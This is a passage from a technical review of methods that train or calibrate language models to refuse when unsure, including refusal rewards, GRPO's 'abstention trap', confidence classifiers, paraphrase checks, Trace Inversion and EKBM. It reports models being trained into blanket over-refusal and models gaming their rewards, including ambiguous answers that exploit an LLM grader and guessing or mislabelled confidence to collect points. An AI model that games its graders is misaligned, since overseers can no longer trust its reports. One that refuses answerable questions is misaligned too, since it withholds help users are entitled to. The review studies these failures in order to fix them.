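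Wei and colleagues also varied the refusal reward. They tested Llama on CRAG, this time with retrieved documents.

| Refusal reward | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1/4 | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 1/2 | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| +0.5 | 3/4 | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

Refusals increased with the threshold. Wei and colleagues conclude that a neutral reward gives the best balance, but their main score is correct answers minus wrong ones, which is also what the neutral reward trains the model to maximise. If a refusal is worth half a point to the user, the positive reward scores 51.6 and the neutral one 49.2.

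*KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, June 2025) trains reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. A correct answer earns 2 points, a refusal earns 1 and a wrong answer loses 1. The model can earn up to one more point, equal to the share of claims in its reasoning that an external knowledge base supports. GPT-4o-mini splits the reasoning into claims and checks each one. A further point depends on the format.

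Without the reward for factual reasoning, answering has a higher expected reward than refusing when 2p − (1 − p) > 1, where p is the probability that the answer is correct, so the threshold is p = 2/3. If answers received the full point for factual reasoning and refusals received none of it, the threshold would fall to 1/3.

The researchers tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on 300 questions from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. Training reduced wrong answers from 78.0% to 57.7% and increased refusals from 20.3% to 40.7%. The model got only five questions right before training, so its accuracy had little room to fall, and it got five right afterwards too. A model that followed either threshold would have refused nearly every question, but the trained model still answered 59% of them, and 97% of those answers were wrong.

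The factual reward, which checks the model's reasoning, contributed little to this result. With only the format and outcome rewards, the model gave wrong answers to 60.7% of the SimpleQA questions, about three points more than with the full reward. On ChineseSimpleQA, a similar set in Chinese, wrong answers fell from 58.3% to 41.0% without the factual reward, but correct answers also fell, from 6.7% to 4.0%.

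Ren and colleagues then changed the refusal reward from +1 to −1, the same as for a wrong answer, which put the threshold at zero. Refusals rose at first, then fell sharply as the model learned to guess. By the end, the model refused 8.7% of the ChineseSimpleQA questions, down from 25.7% before training, and answered 84.3% wrongly, up from 68.3%.

They call this *reward hacking*, raising the reward without doing what the designers intended. Here guessing was the best policy under the reward as designed, so the fault was in how points were assigned rather than in a loophole. They attribute the early rise in refusals to the penalty for wrong answers, but refusals carried the same penalty. The factual reward may explain it better. When an answer has a 2% chance of being right, even a small advantage in supported claims means that refusing earns more reward on average.

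### Why a fixed reward can fail in training

The break-even rule describes the best policy for a given reward, but training may not reach it. GRPO samples a group of responses to each question and gives each response an *advantage*:

A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose that a group of eight responses contains one correct answer, two refusals and five wrong answers, with rewards of +1, 0 and −1. The mean reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.71. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of about 2.1 for the correct answer, 0.7 for each refusal and −0.7 for each wrong answer. Training therefore makes refusals more likely. This is the right result under these rewards, because answering earns more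 than refusing on average only when more than half of the answers are right, and here only one in six was.

If all eight responses earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A model therefore can't learn to answer again if it always refuses, or to start refusing if it never does.

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) show in *KARL* how training can lead to the first of these states. They sampled a group of eight responses to each question from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Most of the groups from which a model could learn when to refuse contained refusals and wrong answers but no correct answers. In such a group, a refusal has a positive advantage whenever it earns more than a wrong answer. The size of the difference doesn't affect the advantage, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. With one refusal and seven wrong answers, the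 refusal's advantage is 2.6 whether the refusal earns +0.5 or −0.9.

Early in training, these groups push the model towards refusing in general before it has learned which questions to refuse. Gao and colleagues call this the *abstention trap*. When they trained Llama on Natural Questions with rewards of +1, 0 and −1, accuracy dropped early at all three batch sizes (64, 128 and 256 questions per update). At 64, the model soon refused every question.

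Refusing every question also earns more reward than Llama did before training. Llama gave 38.7 correct and 55.3 wrong answers per 100 of these questions, for a total reward of −16.6, while refusing everything earns zero. A model can earn much more by refusing only the questions it can't answer, but it first has to learn which ones those are.

The trap is not inevitable. Wei and colleagues trained a Llama model with the same rewards, and it answered 43.8% of Natural Questions correctly, almost the same as before training. They used different training questions, and the untrained model's answers to these were more evenly split between correct and wrong.

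Faulty marking can also cause blanket refusal. Wei and colleagues normally used a language model to mark the answers. When they used a rule-based program instead, the trained model answered no CRAG questions correctly, answered 3.6% wrongly and refused the rest. They attributed this to the program's coarser signal. A program that rejects correct answers because of unexpected wording makes answering seem less likely to succeed, which can push p below the threshold even on questions the model knows.

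Gao and colleagues found that when a language model marked each response as correct, wrong or a refusal, the model being trained began to give ambiguous responses. These could count as correct if they included the answer and as refusals if they did not. The researchers now use software to detect phrases such as "I don't know" first, and the language model marks only the remaining responses.

The opposite failure, in which a model rarely or never refuses, is harder to reverse. Gao and colleagues first trained Llama to maximise correct answers, with no penalty for wrong ones, and then switched to a reward that encouraged refusals. By then the model no longer produced refusals to reinforce. It finished with 55.5% of questions answered correctly, 44.5% answered wrongly and none refused. Training with their full method on questions the model already got right about 90% of the time had a similar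 effect. The model refused only 0.5% of the test questions and answered 51.0% wrongly.

One remedy is to add examples of refusal to the training data. *Knowing When to Quit* (Guan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) addresses *futile reasoning*, in which a model writes a long and plausible derivation for a problem beyond its ability. Its method, CaRL (Capability-aligned Reinforcement Learning), rewards refusal more than futile reasoning and turns failed attempts into training examples of refusal. Guan and colleagues report a substantial reduction in futile reasoning with no loss of performance across levels of difficulty.

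### A reward that follows the model's boundary

KARL, Gao and colleagues' method, changes the reward for refusing as the model learns. A correct answer always gets +1 and a wrong answer always gets −1. The reward for a refusal depends on the eight responses that GRPO already samples. If at least one is correct, the question counts as one the model can answer and a refusal gets −1; otherwise it gets +1. This should avoid dynamic conflicts, in which labels go out of date.

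The break-even rule needs adjusting here because the reward for one response depends on the others. Suppose the other seven responses are all answers, each with probability p of being right. A refusal earns +1 if all seven are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)⁷, and −1 otherwise. An answer earns +1 with probability p and −1 otherwise. Answering therefore has the higher expected reward when

p > (1 − p)⁷

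which holds above about 0.20. This is much lower than the threshold of one half for the fixed reward, so KARL initially gives the model more reason to answer. But if only two of the other seven responses are answers, the threshold is p > (1 − p)², or about 0.38. As refusals become more common, there are fewer chances for a correct answer to appear in the group, and refusing becomes more attractive.

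This may be why the new reward did not avoid overcaution by itself. When it was used throughout training, Llama answered 36.0% of Natural Questions correctly, less than before training. Gao and colleagues therefore divide training into two stages. In the first, half the questions use the new reward and half use a simple one that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Under the simple reward, if no response in a group is correct, they all receive 0, so the group cannot push the model towards refusing. In the second stage, all questions use the new reward.

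The training set was 19,200 questions from Natural Questions, and the tests used separate questions from the same dataset as well as TriviaQA, ARC-C and BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. The table gives correct and wrong answers per 100 questions.

| Model and test | Before training | Reward for correct answers only | Fixed +1, 0, −1 | KARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Natural Questions | 38.7 / 55.3 | 56.3 / 43.7 | 34.9 / 11.5 | 42.7 / 16.7 |
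| Llama, TriviaQA | 71.6 / 27.1 | 76.8 / 23.2 | 61.4 / 6.3 | 67.9 / 8.6 |
| Llama, BioASQ | 55.8 / 43.9 | 66.0 / 34.0 | 39.0 / 4.0 | 57.7 / 9.5 |
| Llama, ARC-C | 81.7 / 18.0 | 82.4 / 17.6 | 71.9 / 10.0 | 80.0 / 10.9 |
| Qwen, Natural Questions | 23.0 / 44.5 | 37.0 / 63.0 | 11.9 / 5.1 | 26.3 / 24.2 |

On Natural Questions, both models gave more correct answers and far fewer wrong ones after KARL training. Few of the methods described so far have achieved this on facts stored in the model's parameters.

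The comparison with the fixed reward is closer. Training with the fixed reward aims to maximise correct answers minus wrong ones, and KARL scored higher on this measure in seven of the eight comparisons (two models on four datasets). The exception was Qwen on Natural Questions, where KARL scored 2.1 and the fixed reward 6.8. For Llama at least, training with the fixed reward therefore failed to find the best policy under that reward, since KARL found a better one. KARL's advantage also depends on how harmful wrong answers are. On Natural Questions, it gave Llama 7.8 more correct answers than the fixed reward and 5.2 more wrong ones, so it is the better choice only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than 1.5 times the benefit of a correct one.

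Gao and colleagues instead use Xu and colleagues' reliability score to rank the methods, which favours refusing about half the questions. They state that KARL has the highest score on every dataset with both models, but their table shows the fixed reward scoring higher on ARC-C with Qwen, at 91.1 against 89.4 for KARL.

The claim that KARL preserves accuracy is true only in comparison with the untrained model. When Llama was trained on the same questions with a reward for correct answers only, it got 56.3% of Natural Questions right, nearly 14 points more than with KARL. With KARL, the model must therefore be refusing some questions that it could have learned to answer in the same training. But it also gave 27 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than with the other reward.

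The method is sensitive to its settings. With four responses per group instead of eight, accuracy on Natural Questions fell to 32.2%, because a small group often contains no correct answer to a question the model can sometimes answer. Sixteen responses did no better than eight. Stopping after the first stage gave 50.6% correct and 31.4% wrong answers.

### Rewarding confidence

The main form of R-Tuning trains a model to attach a statement of confidence to every answer, and reinforcement learning can do the same. For example, An and Xu's semantic confidence reward, published in October 2025, combines a reward for correct answers with a reward for labelling each answer "sure" or "unsure" according to how much ten sampled answers agree. An and Xu treat "unsure" as a refusal.

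An and Xu added the second reward to prevent a form of reward hacking. Without it, a model could collect the full confidence reward by giving the same wrong answer every time and calling it "sure", or by giving ten different answers and calling them all "unsure".

The reward for correctness is the same whichever label the model chooses, so the model loses nothing by attempting an answer and marking it "unsure". It can therefore keep learning to answer while it learns when to express doubt. Llama 3's accuracy on ParaRel, the training dataset, rose from 48.8% to 59.4% with this method, while R-Tuning reduced it to 40.5%. As with other methods that rely on agreement between a model's answers, the drawback is that the model earns the confidence reward for being sure of a mistake that it repeats.

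The method did best where the questions differed from those in training. It had the highest combined F1 score of the methods tested on TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SciQ, with both Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. On ParaRel it scored below R-Tuning with both models (74.3 against 79.0 for Llama). It also did not prevent over-refusal, as Llama's accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 37.1% to 21.7%.

A model can also state its confidence as a number c between 0 and 1. Wei and colleagues contrast their own method with *Beyond Binary Rewards* and similar work, in which the model always answers and the reward depends on both correctness and stated confidence. A standard way to score confidence is to subtract the squared error, (c − y)², where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected penalty is

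p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²

which is smallest when c = p. With p at 0.7, stating 0.7 costs 0.21 on average and stating 1 costs 0.30, so the model does best by reporting its true chance of success. On its own, this penalty could also reward a model for giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating zero confidence. Adding one point for a correct answer removes that incentive. The expected total becomes p − p(1 − p), or p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right.

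Wei and colleagues correctly object that even a perfectly calibrated model will give wrong answers if it always answers, but software can withhold any answer whose stated confidence is below (r + L)/(1 + L). A hospital could set this threshold at 0.95 and a quiz app at 0.3 without retraining the model, whereas the three-valued reward fixes the threshold during training. Filtering by confidence works only if the stated confidence remains accurate on the questions users ask.

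### Should a refusal earn points?

The schemes appear to disagree about whether to reward refusals directly. Here, a question is "within reach" if the model can answer it at least some of the time. This comparison omits the rewards for format and reasoning.

| Scheme | Correct | Wrong | Refusal, within reach | Refusal, out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ren and colleagues | 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
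| Gao and colleagues | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| *Abstain-R1*, answerable questions | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Ren and colleagues think a positive reward for refusing is essential, while Wei and colleagues prefer a neutral one. These positions are compatible, because subtracting 1 from each of Ren and colleagues' rewards makes the refusal reward neutral and the penalty for errors heavier. A correct answer then earns 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −2.

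The main disagreement is over whether the reward for refusing should depend on what the model knows. Before training, Wei and colleagues sampled 256 responses to each question and labelled the question unknown if all were wrong. For unknown questions, a refusal then earned +1 and any other response −1. With retrieved documents, this lowered Llama's average score (correct minus wrong answers) from 25.6 to 23.2, which they blame on the labels staying fixed during training. Gao and colleagues update their labels throughout training, and their method usually beat the neutral reward, which is consistent with this explanation. However, they did not test the same reward with fixed labels, so the benefit could also come from their two-stage training.

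*Abstain-R1* bases its reward for refusing on whether the question is flawed, regardless of whether the model can answer it. Its training data combines ordinary mathematics problems with altered versions that lack necessary information, such as finding x² + y when y is undefined. On a flawed problem, "I don't know" earns 0.3 points, and correctly explaining what is missing earns another 0.7. On a sound problem, "I don't know" loses a point, while a wrong answer has no penalty. A model therefore does best by guessing even when it recognises that a sound problem is too hard for it. This reward teaches a model to detect flawed questions, but it discourages the model from refusing sound questions when it doesn't know the answer.

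The 3-billion-parameter model became much better at detecting flawed questions. Before training, it refused 9.4% of the unanswerable questions in the paper's main test and correctly explained the problem in 0.6%. After training, it refused 68.1% and correctly explained the problem in 55.1%. The researchers also varied the penalty for refusing an answerable question.

| Penalty | Answerable: correct | Answerable: refused | Unanswerable: refused |
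|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% |
| 0.5 | 57.1% | 22.8% | 63.9% |
| 1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% |

Without a penalty, the model refused over a third of the answerable questions. A penalty of 0.5 prevented many of these refusals but also reduced the justified ones. Doubling the penalty should have reduced both kinds further, but justified refusals rose by four points, so differences of this size may be variation between training runs.

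Accuracy on answerable questions also rose, from 48.8% to 57.2%, so the researchers say that these gains did not make the model worse at answering them. But when they left the unanswerable questions out of training, accuracy reached 67.5% and the model refused only 0.5% of the answerable questions. Training the model to refuse as well as answer therefore left its accuracy about ten points lower than training it only to answer.

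## Can rewording a question expose false confidence?

Training a model to refuse usually means it gives fewer correct answers. Another approach leaves the model's parameters unchanged and tests its confidence by rewording the question. Rewording may make people who are bluffing less confident, but it doesn't shake people who know the answer. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fully Exploiting LLM Internal States to Enhance Knowledge Boundary Perception*, apply this idea to language models with a method called consistency-based confidence calibration, or C3.

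### A classifier that reads activations

C3 tests a measure of confidence, which Ni and colleagues get from a small four-layer neural network. This classifier reads the language model's activations at a middle layer (the 16th in Llama 2 7B) and outputs "confident" or "unsure". They train it on 1,000 questions the model answered correctly and 1,000 it answered wrongly. Training changes only the classifier's parameters, so the language model gives the same answers as before. The developer decides what to do with answers labelled "unsure".

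The classifier can read the activations at the end of the question, before the model has written anything, or from the finished answer. Reading them early saves compute because the system can stop as soon as the label is "unsure". Kadavath and colleagues trained a model to make such early predictions in 2022. Ni and colleagues compared early and late predictions on four chat models: Llama 2 7B and 13B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. Their main measure, which they call *alignment*, is the share of questions labelled "confident" when the model's answer is correct or "unsure" when it is wrong. The table shows the average over the four models.

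| Test | Same label every time | Before answering | After answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 71.7% | 72.2% | 73.5% |
| HotpotQA | 77.4% | 78.4% | 78.7% |
| MMLU | 59.9% | 67.3% | 71.1% |

The first column of figures shows what a classifier would score by always giving the more often correct label for that model. On Natural Questions and HotpotQA, the early prediction comes within about a point of the late one, but neither does much better than labelling every answer "unsure". Qwen2's early classifier gave every answer that label on Natural Questions, which Ni and colleagues attribute to insufficient training. With 10,000 training examples, average alignment on Natural Questions rose to 73.5% before answering and 76.6% after. The gap between the two more than doubled, although Ni and colleagues say it hardly changes with more data.

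The classifier does carry information that alignment hides. Llama 3 answered 27.5% of Natural Questions correctly overall, but 54% of those where the early classifier was confident and 57% of those where the late one was. On HotpotQA, it answered 21.6% correctly overall, but 50% where the early classifier was confident and 55% where the late one was.

The early classifier was confident on only 17% of Natural Questions for Llama 3. A system that answered only those questions would skip the other 83%, but it would also lose about two-thirds of the model's correct answers. Skipping a question saves little when answers are a few words long and more when they are longer. Asking the models to explain their reasoning first made the answers longer without markedly widening the gap between early and late predictions.

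### Following one question through C3

C3 uses the late classifier. Suppose someone asks where Blaine Willenborg was born, the model answers "New York", and the classifier labels it "confident". C3 then asks the model to list ten different possible answers. After removing duplicates, it creates four multiple-choice versions of the question, using the first two, four, six and eight answers as options. The model answers each version, and the classifier labels each response. The results in this table are invented.

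| Version | Options | Model's answer | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | New York | Confident |
| Two options | New York, Los Angeles | New York | Unsure |
| Four options | The same, plus Chicago and Miami | Chicago | Unsure |
| Six options | The same, plus Boston and Houston | New York | Unsure |
| Eight options | The same, plus Denver and Atlanta | New York | Unsure |

Write c for the original label, with 1 for "confident" and 0 for "unsure", and c₂, c₄, c₆ and c₈ for the other four labels. C3 changes c from 1 to 0 if

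c₂ + c₄ + c₆ + c₈ ≤ β

and otherwise leaves it alone. Ni and colleagues set β to zero, so C3 withdraws the original confidence only if all four new labels are "unsure", as they are here. A single "confident" would have preserved it. A higher β withdraws confidence more readily.

The rule compares labels and ignores the answers, so the model's choice of New York in three of the four new versions makes no difference. C3 also can't correct the answer, even if the model picks Miami from one of the lists.

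The whole procedure takes six responses instead of one. Since C3 never changes "unsure" to "confident", a system could skip the extra five whenever the original label is "unsure". For Llama 2 7B, that would be 78% of Natural Questions.

The new versions are also harder than the original. Llama 2 7B's accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 26% in the original form to 22% with two options and 14% with eight, even though longer lists contain the right answer more often. Ni and colleagues conclude that the model's own wrong suggestions can mislead it. The model may therefore lose some confidence because the question is harder, even if its original confidence was justified.

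### How much C3 improves the labels

Ni and colleagues measure C3 mainly by the *unknown perception rate*, the share of the model's wrong answers labelled "unsure". The table shows this rate and alignment as percentages, before and after C3, with the classifier reading the last token of each answer.

| Model | Natural Questions: unknown perception | Natural Questions: alignment | HotpotQA: unknown perception | HotpotQA: alignment |
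|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 85.29 / 91.24 | 73.73 / 75.16 | 83.25 / 86.93 | 79.16 / 80.71 |
| Llama 3 8B | 86.74 / 91.53 | 74.73 / 75.56 | 85.66 / 89.85 | 80.77 / 81.35 |
| Qwen2 7B | 78.46 / 84.51 | 70.77 / 72.99 | 80.12 / 85.06 | 75.13 / 76.79 |
| Llama 2 13B | 83.39 / 90.32 | 72.15 / 72.41 | 84.45 / 88.40 | 77.66 / 79.08 |

The unknown perception rate rises by 4.8 to 6.9 points on Natural Questions (5.9 on average) and by 3.7 to 4.9 points on HotpotQA (4.2 on average). The paper's abstract instead gives gains of 5.6 and 4.9 points, and Ni and colleagues kept those figures in the version published at the ACL conference in July 2025. Those figures match the averages obtained by combining these results with a second set, in which the classifier reads activations averaged over the whole answer.

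One entry in the preprint's second set looks like a copying error. The baseline confidence for Llama 2 13B on HotpotQA is identical to the MMLU figure in another table. Using the HotpotQA baseline from that table instead lowers the average gain from 4.9 points to about 4.1.

Alignment rises by only 0.3 to 2.2 points, because C3 also marks some correct answers as "unsure". The unknown perception rate doesn't measure these errors. C3 can only change labels from confident to unsure, so it can't lower the rate, and a classifier that labelled everything "unsure" would score 100%.

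It is fairer to compare C3 with withdrawing the same amount of confidence at random. For Llama 2 7B on Natural Questions, C3 reduced the share of answers labelled "confident" by about a third, from 21.6% to 14.2%. Relabelling a random third of the confident answers would catch about a third of the confident errors and raise the unknown perception rate by 5.0 points, compared with just under six for C3. Averaged over the four models, random relabelling would have achieved 4.8 of the 5.9 points that C3 gained on Natural Questions and 3.2 of the 4.2 on HotpotQA. Using C3 to select the answers, rather than selecting them at random, therefore adds only about one point on each dataset.

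A developer could also make the original classifier stricter by requiring a higher score before it outputs "confident". This needs no extra responses from the model, but Ni and colleagues do not compare this approach with C3.

### Comparing answers across paraphrases

C3 requires access to a model's activations, which the makers of proprietary models rarely provide. *Just rephrase it!* (Yang, Chen and Pitas, 2024) describes a method that needs only text. The model writes ten rewordings of a multiple-choice question and answers each one, always choosing its most probable response. The most common answer becomes the prediction, and its share of the ten answers becomes the confidence score. This resembles measuring agreement among repeated samples, but the variation comes from the wording of the question.

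They tried four kinds of rewording: replacing words with synonyms, changing the sentence structure, rewriting the question more freely, and making it longer. Synonyms and longer questions worked best. The table compares the results for longer questions with those from asking the original question once and using the model's probability for its answer. Both sets of results are for ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions.

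| Model | Accuracy: original / reworded | AUROC: probability / rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 74.2% / 60.2% | 0.741 / 0.847 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.3% / 37.3% | 0.621 / 0.687 |
| Llama 2 13B | 50.8% / 44.1% | 0.669 / 0.784 |

Rewording separates right answers from wrong ones better than the model's probabilities do, but it also produces more wrong answers. Yang, Chen and Pitas suggest that some rewordings destroy the question's meaning. In one example, the original question asks which part of the digestive system first causes chemical changes to food, and the answer is saliva. A longer rewording adds a phrase about enzyme secretion, which could steer a model towards the two wrong options that mention enzymes.

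Errors caused by rewording can inflate AUROC, because a garbled rewording that produces scattered answers creates an error that is easy to detect. The *Brier score* reflects both the added errors and how well they are detected. It sums the squared differences between the probability assigned to each option and the truth (1 for the right option and 0 for the others). Across three models and three datasets, the best rewordings had a higher AUROC than the model's probabilities in all nine comparisons, but a worse Brier score in seven. Keeping the answer to the original question and using the rewordings only to measure confidence would avoid the loss of accuracy.

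The paper also explains mathematically why counting answers can work. Let z be the average activation at the model's final layer over many rewordings, ε the shift that one rewording causes, and w the direction that separates the leading answer, A, from the runner-up, B. The model picks A when w·(z + ε) > 0. If the shifts w·ε follow a standard logistic distribution, the share of rewordings that produce A is

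P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·z))

which is also the probability the model itself gives to A at the average activation z. When w·z is 0.85, for example, A should appear in about seven of ten rewordings. The proof covers two possible answers, and the shifts that the researchers measured were often close to this distribution.

This result also means that counting answers across rewordings can't show that a model's probability is wrong, though it can recover a probability that a closed model doesn't report. A model that gives a false answer a probability of 95% will repeat it in about 19 of every 20 rewordings.

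Disagreement among a model's answers can also mislead. *Can LLM Rerankers Predict Their Own Ranking Performance?* (2026) cites evidence that agreement among answers becomes less useful when a question has several right answers. For example, if a model is repeatedly asked to name a Dickens novel and gives a different one each time, it may know all of them.

### Checking which question the model answered

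Trace Inversion, which Gourabathina, Padhi and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Answering the Wrong Question*, reconstructs the question from the model's reasoning. They argue that a model which answers when it should refuse has often answered a different question from the one the user asked. The method has three steps:

1. The model answers the question and writes out its reasoning.
2. The same model sees only the reasoning and infers what the question was.
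3. The system compares the inferred question with the original and refuses if they differ.

The comparison combines the votes of three checks. One measures the similarity of the two questions' embeddings (lists of numbers that represent their meaning), one asks the model itself, and one uses Granite Guardian, a separate IBM model that detects unsupported content.

One test question describes a grandson and his grandfather trying to book a cab and asks which of them was not comfortable using the phone. The description doesn't give enough information to tell. The method reconstructed a question from the reasoning of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, but this question was about who was *more likely* to be uncomfortable, which invites a stereotype about age. The embedding check did not detect the difference, but Granite Guardian did.

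Gourabathina and colleagues tested four models of 14 to 120 billion parameters on nine datasets. They measured how often the system was right to answer or refuse, where refusing is right if its answer would be wrong. This is the same quantity as alignment in the C3 study. Trace Inversion beat all five competitors in 33 of 36 comparisons. For each model, its average score across the datasets was 11 to 18 points higher than the best competitor's.

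The comparison included token probability, stated confidence and methods in which other models challenge or review the answer, but not agreement among samples or paraphrases. The main results also omit how often each model answered correctly. A system that never refuses gets a score equal to the model's accuracy, so a high score on a dataset where the model is usually right is weak evidence that the system refuses at the right times.

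The method's clearest advantage is on questions that nobody can answer as posed. On the three datasets that include such questions, its score was 3 to 7 points lower than on related datasets without them, while the competitors' scores dropped by 14 to 20 points on average. It is less clear how much the method helps when a model lacks a fact. If a model wrongly reasons that Blaine Willenborg was born in New York, the reconstructed question will probably match the original, and the method will accept the false answer.

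### Errors that survive every version

In the C3 experiments, between 58% and 78% of the wrong answers originally labelled "confident" kept that label, depending on the model and dataset. Of all the answers still labelled "confident" after C3, between 37% and 49% were wrong.

Some mistaken "confident" labels survived because the rule is lenient and keeps the original if even one of the four new labels is also "confident". A stricter rule would still miss an error the model makes with full confidence in every wording. The associated errors that Cheang and colleagues identified, which draw on something the model has learned about the subject, are also hard to detect from activations. For LLaMA-3-8B, a classifier reading the last token reached an AUROC of 0.93 when separating unassociated errors from correct answers, but only 0.69 for associated ones. Token probability scored 0.86 on unassociated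 errors and 0.49 on associated ones, no better than chance.

Rewording is unlikely to break a learned association. A paraphrased question about Barack Obama's birthplace still contains his name, which can prompt the same false answer, Chicago. A multiple-choice version may list Chicago as an option. An appendix to the study reports that consistency-based methods also perform poorly on these errors. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) describes similar cases of overconfidence, in which the wrong answer is popular or often appears with the subject.

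Trace Inversion could catch the Obama error if the model's reasoning drifted to where he lived or worked, because the reconstructed question would then differ from the original. If the reasoning only asserted that he was born in Chicago, the two questions would match and the method would miss the error. Cheang and colleagues recommend adding external checks, such as retrieved documents or a separate fact-checking system, because the model's internal signals can't reliably expose this kind of mistake.

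## How does a fast model hand its uncertain predictions to a slower one?

A system that detects a doubtful answer can refuse to give it or have it checked. Explicit Knowledge Boundary Modeling (EKBM), which Zheng and colleagues published in March 2025, has a slower model check it. A fast model first labels each of its predictions "sure" or "unsure". The system uses the sure ones immediately and passes the rest to a *refinement model*, which reasons about each one step by step, then keeps, corrects or removes it.

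"Fast" and "slow" describe how much the models write, not how large they are. In the main experiments, both were versions of LLaMA3-8B.

### Reading a conversation instead of recalling a fact

Zheng and colleagues tested EKBM only on *dialogue state tracking*, in which a program records what a customer chatting with a booking service has asked for so far. The record consists of slots and values, such as "hotel price range: cheap" or "restaurant area: centre". The main dataset was MultiWOZ 2.4, whose test conversations have 30 slots covering hotels, restaurants, attractions, taxis and trains.

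The usual score is *joint goal accuracy*, which *MultiWOZ 2.4* (Ye, Manotumruksa and Yilmaz, 2021) defines as the share of turns in which every slot is right. By this strict standard, the best of the eight older trackers they tested got only 73.6% of turns right, although it got 98.9% of individual slots right.

The task differs from factual questions because the conversation contains nearly everything the model needs. Mistakes come from misreading the conversation or not knowing the annotators' conventions. In one example, a customer asks to leave Cambridge "sometime after 7:00" and then accepts a 7:59 train. The fast model records the departure time as 7:59. The refinement model changes this to 07:00, because the annotators record the time the customer originally requested and write the hour with two digits.

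A slower model can fix this kind of mistake by rereading the conversation with the conventions in mind, but it can't work out where Blaine Willenborg was born by rereading the question. Good results on this task are therefore weak evidence that EKBM would help when the needed fact is missing from a model's parameters.

### Training the fast model to label its predictions

EKBM ranks the four possible outcomes for a prediction as follows:

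correct and sure > correct and unsure > wrong and unsure > wrong and sure

Labelling a correct prediction "unsure" leads to an unnecessary check, whereas a wrong prediction labelled "sure" goes into the record unchecked. The refinement model also can't fill in a slot that the fast model left out, because it only reviews proposed values. It is therefore better for the fast model to propose a doubtful value and label it "unsure" than to omit it.

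The first of two training stages is supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 examples built from the model's own outputs. Predictions that match the annotations are labelled "sure", while the others are labelled "unsure" and keep their wrong values. This teaches the model to express doubt about the kinds of mistakes it makes. In R-Tuning, by contrast, "I am unsure" always follows a correct answer.

Some of these labels are probably wrong. Ye and colleagues corrected the annotations in 41% of the validation and test turns but left the training set unchanged. If the training set has similar errors, some correct predictions will get the label "unsure".

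The second stage uses DPO on 2,000 examples. It needs a way to decide which of two outputs for the same conversation is better, and EKBM uses a *weighted F1* score. Suppose the fast model makes S sure predictions, of which s are correct, and U unsure ones, of which u are correct, in a conversation with N slots to fill. Weighted precision and recall can be written as

P = (s + α₁u) / (S + α₁U)

R = (s + α₂u) / N

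and weighted F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R). The weights α₁ and α₂ lie between 0 and 1. In the EKBM experiments, 0.25 and 0.75 worked best.

For example, suppose there are five slots to fill and the model makes six predictions, four of them correct. The table shows how the score depends on the labels.

| Labels | P | R | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four correct ones sure, two wrong ones unsure | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
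| Three correct ones sure, the other three unsure | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| All six sure | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| All six unsure | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Raising α₁ increases the penalty for wrong predictions, even those the model labels "unsure", so the model makes fewer unsure predictions. Raising α₂ gives more credit for correct predictions labelled "unsure", which encourages the model to make more of them.

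### Accuracy and the cost of refinement

The other two datasets were BiTOD, which is bilingual, and SGD, the Schema-Guided Dialogue dataset. The table gives joint goal accuracy after refinement for LLaMA3-8B, with the share of predictions sent for refinement in brackets.

| Fast model | MultiWOZ | BiTOD | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned, everything refined | 36.0% (100%) | 36.5% (100%) | 13.6% (100%) |
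| Untuned, states its confidence | 36.7% (87%) | 28.0% (81%) | 9.0% (90%) |
| Untuned, token probability | 24.2% (36%) | 24.9% (50%) | 9.6% (57%) |
| Untuned, agreement among ten samples | 20.7% (69%) | 24.9% (58%) | 4.4% (97%) |
| EKBM, first stage only | 53.8% (32.7%) | 60.1% (20.0%) | 27.6% (51.2%) |
| EKBM, both stages | 56.3% (27.7%) | 65.0% (10.5%) | 28.1% (40.7%) |

On MultiWOZ, EKBM refined just over a quarter of its predictions, and the share of turns it got right was 20 points higher than the untuned model's with every prediction refined. Results with Qwen2.5-7B were similar, at 53.2%, 63.6% and 28.5% on the three datasets.

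The figure in brackets counts each refined prediction as one unit, however much text the refinement model generates. It also understates how often a customer has to wait, because a single uncertain prediction delays the whole turn. If each turn had five predictions, each with an independent 27.7% chance of being uncertain, about 80% of turns would be delayed. The true share is likely to be lower, because uncertain predictions probably cluster in difficult turns.

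More refinement does not always help. Zheng and colleagues also built the DPO examples from the model as it was before the first stage. It made more mistakes then, so the examples contained more uncertain predictions and the trained model became more cautious. In theory, a perfect refinement model would have produced a better final record from this version's predictions, but the actual one left some errors in place, so the result on MultiWOZ was two points lower (54.3%).

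Results also depended on the refinement model. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model did poorly, while a 70-billion-parameter one came close to GPT-4o. The researchers also trained their own refinement model on reasoning written by GPT-4o, and it was substantially more accurate.

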